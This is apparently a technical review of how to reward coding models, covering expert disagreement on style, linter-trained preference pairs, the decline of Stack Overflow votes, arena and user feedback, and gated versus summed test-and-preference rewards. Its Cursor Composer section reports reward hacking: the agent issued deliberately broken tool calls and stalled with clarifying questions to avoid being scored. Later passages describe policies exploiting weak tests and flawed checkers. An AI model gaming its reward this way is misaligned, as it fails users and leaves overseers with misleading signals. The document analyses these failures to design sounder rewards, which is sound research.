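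Mokhova and colleagues then recruited 73 experts with computer science degrees, and three of them judged each pair of programs. They used a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option. Disagreement was the average difference between any two experts' ratings. For example, one pair of Fibonacci programs, which included a heavily commented version, received ratings of 5, 1 and 1. The three differences are 4, 4 and 0, so the disagreement is 2.67.

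| Difference between the programs | Average disagreement |
|---|---|
| Readability | 1.49 |
| Complexity | 1.67 |
| Modularity | 1.81 |
| Commenting | 1.93 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |

For comparison, two people who chose numbers from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 on average. The experts differed by about that much on commenting, and by about a point and a half on readability. Mokhova and colleagues chose not to report a standard measure of agreement because they regard these questions as having no correct answer.

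This is compatible with the experiment by Figl and colleagues, in which comments made code seem more helpful, because a group can prefer comments on average while its members disagree strongly. Figl and colleagues also asked a different question, whether code in a forum answer was helpful, and their participants included novices. Mokhova and colleagues asked experts what they would choose in their daily work, where they may find a comment on every line a nuisance.

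Disagreement among voters limits what a reward model can learn from votes. If half of all voters prefer heavily commented code and half prefer sparse comments, the Bradley-Terry formula gives both versions the same score, however many votes there are. If 55% prefer heavy comments, the reward model learns a small preference that 45% of users don't share. In a survey by Mokhova and colleagues, 25 software engineers said these choices depend on the project's requirements, but a vote count doesn't record which project the voter had in mind.

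Readability remains the most promising of the four for a shared reward, since the experts disagreed least about it. But the pairs in this study were designed to differ clearly, and the experts could read a description of the difference. Forum voters compare answers that differ in many ways at once, and nobody tells them which difference to judge.

Language models can't easily replace the voters. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between two styles described in words, and then between two programs written in those styles. GPT-5 mini chose the program that matched its stated preference only 25% of the time. Several other models looked consistent, but swapping the order of the options showed that they had mostly been choosing by position.

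### Style rewards without votes

Linters offer another way to reward style. They apply fixed rules, give the same result every time and don't depend on an answer's age or its author's reputation. They can also distinguish between working programs that tests can't separate. In *Enhancing the Non-Functional Quality Compliance of LLM-Generated Code through Quality-Aware Preference Learning*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used linters to create preference pairs in which both programs pass. The missing study of Stack Overflow would have the same design, but with votes in place of linter results.

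A model wrote 100 programs for each of 5,000 programming problems. Pylint, Flake8 and SonarQube then checked the programs that passed every test against a combined 527 distinct rules. GPT-4 repaired one violation at a time, changing as little of the program as possible. If the repaired program still passed the tests and no longer broke the rule, it was paired with the original as the better version. This produced 3,106 pairs covering 164 kinds of violation. In 63% of the pairs, the repair changed fewer than a tenth of the tokens.

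Because the two programs in a pair are nearly identical, most tokens carry no information about style. Lu and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to the tokens in the repaired lines. For the better program, the weight of such a token is

weight = 1 + P(token in the worse program) / P(token in the better program)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token at that point, and the researchers cap the ratio at 2. If the model gives the worse token a probability of 0.6 and the better one 0.3, the weight is 3. Once these have become 0.1 and 0.8, the weight is about 1.13. Training therefore concentrates on habits that the model hasn't yet changed. A further term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on all the other tokens, to protect correctness.

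The next table shows results for two models with 7 billion parameters. "Clean" is the share of programs in which the tools found no violations, and "solved" is the share of problems for which at least one of five programs passed the tests.

| Model and benchmark | Clean before (%) | Clean after (%) | Solved before (%) | Solved after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP | 3.3 | 39.6 | 64.4 | 65.6 |
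| DeepSeek-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 19.8 | 56.8 | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, CodeContests | 11.7 | 67.5 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP | 18.5 | 64.6 | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 26.0 | 46.1 | 17.9 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeContests | 8.6 | 48.8 | 17.6 | 18.7 |

The share of clean programs at least doubled in five of the six cases, and correctness hardly changed in most of them. The results depended on the training method as well as the data. Lu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation, a common method that treats all tokens alike. On CodeContests, 22.4% of that model's programs were clean, compared with 48.8% for the model trained with weighted tokens.

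These results show that a model can learn to follow a linter's rules without losing correctness. They are weaker evidence that the code became easier to read, because the same 527 rules created the training pairs and scored the results. Some rules target code that is hard to read, such as deeply nested loops, but others cover naming and formatting conventions. When only 3.3% of a model's programs are clean, some rules probably flag nearly everything. Lu and colleagues also report a user study in which developers consistently preferred code from the trained models, which suggests that the rules partly match developers' preferences.

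Asking for style in the prompt can reduce the share of problems a model solves more than training for style does. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, adding five style instructions to a request lowered that share by about 6% on average, relative to the original share. The best model followed all five instructions on fewer than half of the tasks. However, Claude 4 Opus solved slightly more of the practical tasks with the instructions than without them. Zhong and colleagues suggest using their checking programs as rewards in training, but they did not try it.

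A policy could exploit such a reward too. For example, if a rule requires a description of every function, the policy may earn the reward with a description that only repeats the function's name and adds no information.

Linters do adapt faster than votes when an idiom changes. One of the 30 instructions tells the model to use `pathlib`, Python's newer file-handling library, instead of several older functions. A similar rule could flag `OrderedDict.fromkeys` wherever an ordinary dictionary would do, and it would take effect as soon as somebody added it. On Stack Overflow, the dict answer would have to overtake an answer that had been collecting votes for years.

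But a linter checks only the rules someone has written. Without a rule about removing duplicates, it would rate the loop and the dict answer equally, as the test does. Voters can favor one answer without a written rule, although their votes don't show whether they chose it for its idiom, speed or brevity.

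## Can feedback from people using coding assistants replace forum votes?

Votes can keep a reward up to date only if people go on posting and judging new answers, and on Stack Overflow they have nearly stopped. Users asked 969 questions there in September 2026, down from a peak of 207,169 in March 2014, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. The monthly count had already fallen to 109,120 by November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so AI assistants didn't start the decline. It then fell to 17,915 in about two years. The exact figures depend on the query date. For July 2026, an earlier query found 1,442 questions and KIberblick found 1,175.

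The evidence on votes is older. Stack Overflow statistics from 2023, covered in The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter's *Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?*, showed votes falling along with questions and visits. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) found no significant change in how readers voted on a typical post up to June 2023, so votes on new posts probably fell roughly in line with the number of posts. No vote count from 2026 seems to have been published, but there are now very few new posts to vote on. If every new question yielded one preference pair, it would take almost 1,300 years at September's rate to collect as many pairs as WorldPM used.

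### An ageing archive

Stack Overflow's archive holds about 24 million questions. Based on the yearly totals in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), users asked only about 1.3 million of them between the start of 2023 and July 2026, fewer than in 2016 alone. In a dataset built from the whole archive, about 95% of the questions would date from before 2023, and only about 0.5% from 2025 and 2026. Old answers still collect votes, but few of those votes can concern new libraries.

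The questions people still ask are harder and lean towards rarer and newer subjects. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions had fallen from about 33% to 7%, and the share of advanced ones had risen from 15% to 54%. Subjects with few earlier questions also gained share. For example, the share for the OpenAI API tag rose from 0.008% to 0.150%. But even if 0.15% of September's questions were about that API, that would be only one or two questions. A library released this year may therefore get no votes that are useful for training.

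Specialist sites have declined too. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a site for developers who work with the Ethereum blockchain, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. The median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours.

Recent voters may also be judging a different kind of writing. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) found that words typical of language models became more common on sites with a lot of code, partly in answers by people who had posted there throughout. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) studied people who had mostly asked questions before ChatGPT. In the year after its release, these people wrote more answers, which resembled ChatGPT's more closely, and askers accepted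 a smaller share of them. Votes on machine-written answers could help a reward model, but Stack Overflow banned such answers, so people who post them have good reason not to label them.

Stack Overflow disputes that its site is dying. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says that 64% of respondents to its latest survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also come to the site to check answers written by AI. It has launched a beta service where AI agents share and verify solutions, which might produce many new judgements, though not from humans.

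### Votes cast after running the code

One replacement for forum votes is votes from an arena like LMArena. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that runs the code. A user makes a request, two unnamed models answer, and the site runs both programs in a sandbox. It shows the results only when both are ready, so that a faster model gains no advantage. The user can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code, and then votes for one of the answers, a tie or "both bad".

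The site collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses in five months. Some of the conversations came from 15 expert volunteers whom Zhuo and colleagues had recruited. They kept only conversations in which the user had made at least two requests and the code had run, which left 4,731 votes.

They then tested whether language models could predict these votes. Each of 15 models judged the answers twice, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it, such as error logs and screenshots. The judge could choose either answer or a tie, so random guessing would score about 33%. Here are five of the 15:

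| Judge | Code only (%) | With execution results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9 | 48.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 |

Thirteen judges improved by 1.7 to 9.2 points. The gains were largest for diagrams, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B went from 56.4% to 76.5%. That makes sense, because a diagram is hard to picture from its source code.

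The two InternVL3 models got worse. The larger one fell from 60.0% to 42.9% on web pages, but both improved on problem solving, where the output is more often text, so they may have had trouble with the screenshots. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the drops to instability in handling several kinds of input at once. Execution results therefore help only a judge that can interpret them, and a developer would need to check that a judge can do so before using it as a reward.

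The experiment doesn't show that people vote more accurately after running code. The voters had seen the results of running it, so a judge given the same results should agree with the voters more often, whether or not the voters were right. Testing accuracy would require a second group of people to vote on the same answers without running them, and a good set of tests to check both groups' votes against. Users who run code also see only how it behaves in the cases they try.

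The collection has 4,731 votes, far fewer than WorldPM's 15 million pairs. It could still be large enough to be useful, since WorldPM's fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 used only about 7,000 pairs. However, Zhuo and colleagues used the votes to rank models and test judges, not to train a policy.

### What people do with the code

A company with a popular coding product can get far more feedback by recording what users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, first tried this with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version:

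- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model suggests nothing

If the user has probability p of accepting a suggestion, its average reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A suggestion is therefore worth making only when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all the benefit came from showing them fewer bad ones.

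In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits whole projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor gives users the current version of the model, converts their responses into rewards, and updates the model. It then tests the new version on a set of benchmarks and releases it if it doesn't do much worse on any of them. Speed matters because the update works best on answers that the current model wrote, so feedback is out of date after a few updates.

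Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. With the newly trained version, the agent's edits stayed in the project 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner. Cursor was evaluating its own product, and it gives neither the underlying rates nor the margins of error. The first two measures also seem close to what the reward was built from, so an improvement in them shows that the training worked as intended but is weaker evidence that the code got better. Users would probably also keep the insecure snippet that accepts any certificate.

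Composer learned two ways to exploit the reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task and thereby avoid a negative reward. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and the agent succeeds at a certain kind of task one time in five. An honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, so a broken call, which in effect earns 0, is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

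The second exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are welcome when a request is vague, but nothing in the reward made it better to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

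In both cases, Composer had learned to avoid being scored. Tab's reward is designed to allow this, because programmers often want an editor to suggest nothing, whereas an agent that does nothing has failed at its job.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, and that each attempt amounts to a bug report. This is partly true. Users would surely notice an agent that kept asking questions, but their annoyance can correct the policy only if the reward reflects it. Cursor had discarded the examples with broken tool calls, so the reward did not reflect users' annoyance with those.

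### What people write next

Users also judge an assistant in their next message. "No, revert it" is a clear rejection, and repeating the request in other words is a milder one. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team trained a model on such replies. The data came from senior engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. It contains 125,528 trajectories (complete records of a working session), divided into 535,737 rounds, each consisting of one user message and everything the assistant did in response.

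A language model, Qwen-Plus, labelled each round positive, neutral or negative according to how the user reacted. It had to quote the user's words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt. It also recorded whether the reaction was fair, since a user may reject work that follows the instructions exactly. Leaving out the opening task descriptions, the labels were:

- Neutral: 76.6%
- Negative: 20.0%
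- Positive: 3.5%

People complain about failures but usually move on to the next request after a success, so many of the neutral rounds are probably successes. Complaints were fairly easy to recognise, and the judge was highly confident in 81.8% of its negative labels, compared with 18.7% of its neutral ones. Execution errors accounted for 56.6% of complaints and misunderstandings for 21.1%.

The team decided against training a reward model on these labels, because it expected a stronger policy to learn to exploit one. Instead it adapted KTO, the method that learns from answers labelled good or bad, to work on spans. A span is a stretch of the assistant's output with a single positive or negative label. For each span, training computes

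r = sum over the span's tokens of [log P(token, current model) − log P(token, starting model)]

so r is positive if the span has become more likely since training began. With z as a running average of r over recent spans, the loss is

positive span: −λ₁ × sigmoid(β(r − z))

negative span: −λ₂ × sigmoid(−β(r − z))

where β and the two λs are settings. Take a rejected span, with z at 0 and the settings at 1. If the model has become twice as likely to write it, r is 0.69 and the loss is −0.33. If the model has become half as likely to write it, r is −0.69 and the loss is −0.67. Training lowers the loss, so it makes the rejected span less likely. On neutral rounds the model simply learns to imitate the assistant. One bad round in a long session therefore doesn't count against the good ones, as it would with a single label for the whole session.

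The team compared span-level training with ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates every round regardless of its label. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, span-level training raised the model's success rate from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on Aone-bench, an internal benchmark. The SWE-bench tasks are scored by running tests, so the engineers' replies evidently contained information about whether code works. The team compared the best saved version of each model, which may inflate the results somewhat, but span-level training came first on all five benchmarks.

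A simpler method still trained the model to imitate rejected rounds, but gave them less weight. This helped only when the reduction was small. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the model scored 41.8% with equal weights, 44.4% with a weight of 0.8 on rejected rounds, and 37.2% when the team left those rounds out of the loss. A rejected round can contain an hour of sensible work and one mistake, so leaving it out discards many good examples.

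The model also seemed to behave better on bugs it failed to fix, which a pass/fail test couldn't have taught it to do. On those tasks, a language model scored it 34.5% higher for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication.

### How the new sources compare with votes

| | Forum votes | BigCodeArena | Cursor's Composer | Qwen's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Any reader who can vote | Volunteers, including 15 experts | The product's users | Senior engineers at the company |
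| Did they run the code? | Unknown | Yes | Often, presumably | Often, presumably |
| Whose code they judge | Mostly other people's | Ten models' | The current policy's | A coding assistant's |
| Delay | Hours to years | Minutes | Usually under an hour | Until the next message |
| Privacy | Already public | Users' requests go to model providers | Private work | Private work |
| Public data | Yes | Yes | No | No |

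The biggest advantage of the new sources for training a policy is that people judge code written by models, which vote-trained reward models can misjudge. Composer's users judge code from the current policy, so the feedback changes when the policy's style does. Assistants also get feedback on the libraries people are currently using, including ones never discussed on Stack Overflow.

However, each piece of feedback usually comes from one person, so it is more like an asker accepting an answer than a vote count. On a forum, another reader can point out years later that an answer no longer works. Nobody else sees the assistant's answer, so a user who is happy with a faulty one will probably never learn of the fault. As with votes, feedback from more users averages out random mistakes but not ones that many users share.

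Privacy limits who can use the feedback. BigCodeArena publishes its data after removing personal details, though Zhuo and colleagues can't guarantee that they caught everything. Most other arenas are too small to be a substitute, and Zhuo and colleagues counted only 114 released records from Copilot Arena. Cursor's and Qwen's feedback comes from people's working code, which the companies could hardly publish. Stack Overflow's posts carry Creative Commons licences, so anyone can build a reward model from the votes and check it against the original pages. A company with a large coding product can already replace forum votes with user feedback, but researchers without one still depend on a few thousand arena votes and a forum archive that mostly predates 2023.

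## How can tests and human preference be combined in one reward?

Tests separate working code from broken code, and a preference score can rank the programs that work. GRPO takes a single reward for each attempt, so a developer who has both signals must combine them. Depending on the formula, a popular but broken answer may receive a higher reward than a working one.

### Adding the scores or gating one with the other

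Let t be the test result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let v be a preference score between 0 and 1, for example from a reward model trained on votes, and let k set how much preference counts. Two simple formulas are

sum = t + kv

gate = t(1 + kv)

With the sum, a high preference score can offset failed tests. The gate multiplies the whole reward by t, so preference counts only when the tests pass. The table applies both formulas to the duplicate-removing answers, with k = 2 and invented preference scores. The answer that uses a set is short and tidy, so a reward model that doesn't detect the lost order might give it 0.9.

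| Answer | t | v (invented) | Sum | Gate | GRPO advantage with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | −1.55 |
| Dict | 1 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | +0.78 |
| Loop | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.19 |
| OrderedDict | 1 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | +0.97 |

The sum gives the broken set answer 1.8 and the working loop 1.4. The gate gives them 0 and 1.4.

Setting k below 1 would also fix the order, because v is never above 1 and a passing answer would always earn more than a failing one. But if every attempt at a problem fails, the sum still gives the highest reward to the best-liked failing program. The gate gives every attempt 0, so the policy learns nothing from that problem.

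The gate also needs a modest k. In the table, the loop passes its test but has a slightly negative advantage because its reward is below the group's average of 1.6. With k = 0.5, its advantage would be +0.24.

### When every attempt passes

Suppose the policy has stopped writing the set answer. The other three answers all pass, so GRPO would learn nothing from tests alone. With the gate, the dict answer still gets a reward of 2.4, the loop 1.4 and the OrderedDict answer 2.6, which gives them advantages of +0.51, −1.40 and +0.89. Preference breaks the tie, so the policy can keep improving after it has learned to pass the tests.

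It will also pick up any bias in the preference score. Here the older idiom gets the largest advantage, as it might if the score came from old votes. The gate can't correct this because both dictionary answers work.

Another risk is that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences in preference. If the three preference scores were 0.507, 0.502 and 0.508, the advantages would be the same as before, although the differences are a hundred times smaller. Lowering k wouldn't help in a group where everything passes, because k scales the differences and the standard deviation equally and cancels out.

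Differences that small are often noise. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, about 96% of the variance in the scores is error. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, derives a lower bound on the error of GRPO's updates. Other things being equal, the bound doubles when the variance of the rewards for a prompt halves.

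One remedy is to subtract the group's mean but skip the division, as Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares this variant with the original GRPO. The loop's advantage would then be −0.73 with the original scores and −0.007 with the nearly equal ones, so k would matter again. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that skipping the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry-style model, though on general prompts, not coding tasks. The division made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards, so skipping it may do little harm when the reward comes from tests.

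### Does gating work better in practice?

In their survey of reward design for software tasks, Masud and colleagues recommend gating, which means applying preference rewards only after the code has run correctly. They advise against weighted sums in which other scores can offset failed tests, but fixed weighted sums were common in the work they reviewed. Few papers stated whether the scores were put on a common scale before being added.

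The survey's main example of a preference reward that depends on execution is Posterior-GRPO, which its developers have since renamed. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, use the preference score to judge the reasoning a model writes before its code. Their reward is

reward = format + t + t × r

where format is 1 if the answer is laid out correctly and 0 otherwise, and r is a score from 0 to 1 for the reasoning. Apart from the format term, this is the gate with k = 1.

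A 32-billion-parameter model wrote reasoning for each programming problem, then an improved version and a version with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. Fan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of these versions with the Bradley-Terry formula, so no human votes went into r. The reward model isn't very accurate. On 219 hand-checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, its 7-billion-parameter version picked the sound reasoning 62.6% of the time.

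Even so, it helped. The table shows the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter policy solved in one attempt. The average covers nine test sets from four benchmarks.

| Training | Average | LiveCodeBench, easy | LiveCodeBench, medium | LiveCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| GRPO with test and format rewards | 54.9 | 58.5 | 15.1 | 9.7 |
| GRPO with the gated reasoning score added | 58.5 | 68.3 | 20.8 | 9.7 |

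Fan and colleagues also tried two other formulas for the first 500 training steps, a simple sum that added r to the other rewards and a soft gate that multiplied r by the fraction of tests passed. Both did worse than the strict gate on LiveCodeBench, and the sum did worst. Under the sum, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while the policy's success rate stagnated.

The problem was probably that the policy could more easily produce reasoning that the reward model scored highly than working code, and the sum rewarded that reasoning even when the code failed. Reversals like the one between the set answer and the loop weren't the cause, because with k = 1 the sum can't give a failing answer a higher reward than an equally well-formatted passing one.

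Two studies outside coding reached similar conclusions. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that simply combining reward-model scores with right-or-wrong checks can destabilise training, so it keeps the scores within limits set by the checks. *VeriGate* (2026), which scores the individual steps of an answer, found that a gate worked better than adding the final result to every step with a fixed weight.

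Adding a second score to the test result can work. Shum and colleagues got their best results this way, using the score from SWE-RM, a model that predicts whether a fix works. But that score and the tests were measuring the same thing. Adding the scores is riskier when the second one measures popularity or style.

*ReCode* shows that a gated score can help a model pass more tests, but the benchmarks measure only correctness, so it doesn't show that people prefer the resulting code.

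### Learning from fixes that people wrote

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, come closer to rewarding human taste. They trained a policy to fix bugs in programs from coding contests, using 22,000 examples that each included a fix written by a person. Alongside the policy they trained a discriminator, a second model that estimates the probability that a person wrote a given fix. The reward is

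reward = t × v

where v is that probability. Because the discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest output, it can learn to spot new habits that people don't share.

With the combined reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the policy's edits stayed about as small as people's. A policy trained on tests alone reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite whole programs, despite an instruction in its prompt not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. Programmers want more from a fix than small edits, but these results are direct evidence that one reward can improve correctness while preserving a human habit that the tests don't measure.

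The gate t(1 + kv) gives any solution that passes the tests a reward of at least 1, whereas the product t × v gives it almost nothing if v is low. Suppose a trick that exploits a weak test always passes but looks odd, with v = 0.05, while an honest attempt passes only one time in ten but has v = 0.8 when it does. With k = 2, the gate gives the trick a reward of 1.1 and honest attempts an average of 0.26. The product gives them 0.05 and 0.08, so it favors honest attempts.

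Damani and colleagues tested multiplying the two rewards on a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with little cheating, while a policy rewarded by the checker alone learned to exploit the checker's flaws. However, multiplying may also give a correct but unusual program almost no reward.

A developer could include votes in such a reward by using them to choose which human answers the discriminator sees. In a separate experiment on story writing, Damani and colleagues used highly rated Reddit stories as the human examples. A developer could do the same with highly upvoted Stack Overflow answers, though the discriminator would then learn their outdated idioms too.

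### Combining preferences in sequence

Another approach is to combine the signals while training the reward model. Paul and Gurevych trained their Themis models this way, first on broad human preferences and then on code preferences.

The first stage includes 12,139 pairs based on forum votes from technical Stack Exchange sites, each setting a high-scoring answer against a well-written but low-scoring one. These make up about 12% of the data listed for this stage. Another 7,068 pairs are based on votes from LMArena. The largest group, 41,924 pairs from a code-search dataset, contrasts relevant code with irrelevant code. The second stage uses commits, deliberately broken programs and measured differences in speed and memory, but no forum votes.

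Paul and Gurevych removed several parts of this recipe from the 8-billion-parameter model to measure what those parts contribute. The table shows average accuracy over all five criteria in their benchmark.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 89.78 |
| Without extra training objectives | 87.23 |
| Without extra objectives or the first stage | 85.14 |
| Without prompts naming the criteria | 87.88 |
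| Full model, prompted with all five criteria at once | 88.16 |

The first stage added about 2 points (second row versus third). The gain was largest for correctness, at 3.0 points, and close to zero for speed and memory use. So broad preferences can help a model recognise working code, as votes did for WorldPM when it had little other preference data. But no version left out only the Stack Exchange pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from votes.

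One of the two extra objectives trains the model to predict the text of the better answer as well as score it. Askell and colleagues had found the same kind of training important when they pretrained on forum votes. The other objective keeps the scores centred on zero.

In training, 65% of examples came with a prompt naming one criterion, 20% with a prompt naming all five and 15% with no prompt. The last row of the table shows that most of the benefit disappears if the model isn't told which criterion matters for the pair it is comparing. A developer who uses such a model as a reward therefore has to decide what v should measure, such as readability or speed.

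Paul and Gurevych also trained a separate model for each criterion and merged the five into one, which scored only 77.07%. They suspect the models' scores were on different scales, because the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between scores. The same problem can affect any reward that adds several models' scores.

### Imitating good code or comparing it with worse code

Developers can also train a policy on preferences without a reward model. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the better program in each pair, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from both programs. For each pair, DPO's loss is

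loss = −log sigmoid(β × (gain of better program − gain of worse program))

where β is a setting and a program's gain is the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become since training began. Only the difference between the gains matters, so both programs can become less likely as long as the worse one falls further.

Yin and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, which start with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. In the only preference pair, the first is preferred to the second. DPO can reduce its loss to zero by moving the probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8. This makes the preferred answer less likely and the third answer more likely, even though the third was never compared with the others. That is harmful if the third answer has a bug, but useful if it is a faster program than the other two.

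They therefore expected fine-tuning to be enough when a best answer can be verified, as with correctness, security and code smells (signs of poor structure, which they detected with Pylint). They expected DPO after fine-tuning to help with speed, complexity and length, where a better program may always exist. They tested this on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The table counts the models for which each method did better.

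| Preference | Best answer verifiable? | Fine-tuning better | Fine-tuning then DPO better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Yes | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Security | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Code smells | Yes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | No | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Complexity | No | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Length | No | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Security has its own benchmark. The other results give the share of 500 problems for which at least one of five programs passed the tests and, where relevant, met the preference. Many of the differences are small. For correctness, the largest Qwen model solved 27.0% of problems after fine-tuning and 25.8% after adding DPO, a difference of six problems.

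The results support the first half of the hypothesis better than the second. Where no best answer can be verified, adding DPO won only 9 of 18 comparisons. It did better when Yin and colleagues looked only at programs that passed. For all six models, for example, it raised the share of passing programs that were shorter than a reference solution. So DPO often made working programs more like the preferred ones, but it sometimes reduced the number of working programs. With Magicoder, for instance, the share of passing programs that were fast rose from 83.7% to 85.3%, while the share of problems with a fast, working solution fell from 21.0% to 18.4%.

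The pairs for speed, complexity and length contained only programs that had passed their tests. This kind of gate on the data didn't fully protect correctness, because DPO never runs the new programs that the policy learns to write. A gate inside GRPO does run those programs.

Yin and colleagues also blended fine-tuning with DPO, shifting weight toward DPO as the policy became more confident in the preferred programs. The blend produced fast, working solutions to more problems than fine-tuning followed by DPO for five of the six models. On correctness, it never beat fine-tuning alone and did worse for four models. All the preferences came from automatic tools, so the study doesn't show how noise in human votes would affect either method.

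### What each design requires

| Design | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | A second score that itself tracks correctness | Popular broken code earns a reward |
| Gate | Reliable tests | Correct code that a bad test rejects earns nothing |
| Product | Reliable tests, and a preference score that is fair to unusual code | Correct but unfamiliar code earns almost nothing |
| Reward model trained in stages | Code preferences labelled by criterion | The score measures the wrong quality |
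| Fixed preference pairs | Pairs in which both programs work, and tests of the trained policy | The policy matches the preference but passes fewer tests |

A gate, which gives the preference reward only to programs that pass the tests, makes test errors more harmful. A correct program that fails a test, which happens often with generated tests, loses both rewards, and an incorrect program that passes can receive both.

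The preference score has to be calibrated. A raw Bradley-Terry score isn't confined to the range from 0 to 1, but a developer can compare each answer with a fixed reference answer to the same question:

v = sigmoid(score of answer − score of reference)

Here v is the predicted chance that people would prefer the answer over the reference. The developer should check these predictions on the policy's own answers, because a reward model trained on forum posts may score them inaccurately.

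Both signals also need checks on held-out data, which for correctness means new problems with tests the policy has never trained on. Masud and colleagues recommend watching for a reward that keeps rising while accuracy doesn't, as happened when Fan and colleagues added the reasoning score directly. They also recommend reporting how results change with the weights, and removing each part of the reward in turn to see what it contributes.

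They also suggest measuring how closely the preference score follows the test results. This check is useful when the reward adds the two together, but it can't validate a preference score used as a tie-breaker, because the answers that score ranks all have the same test results. To validate a tie-breaker, people have to compare pairs of new answers that both pass the tests, without seeing the reward model's scores.
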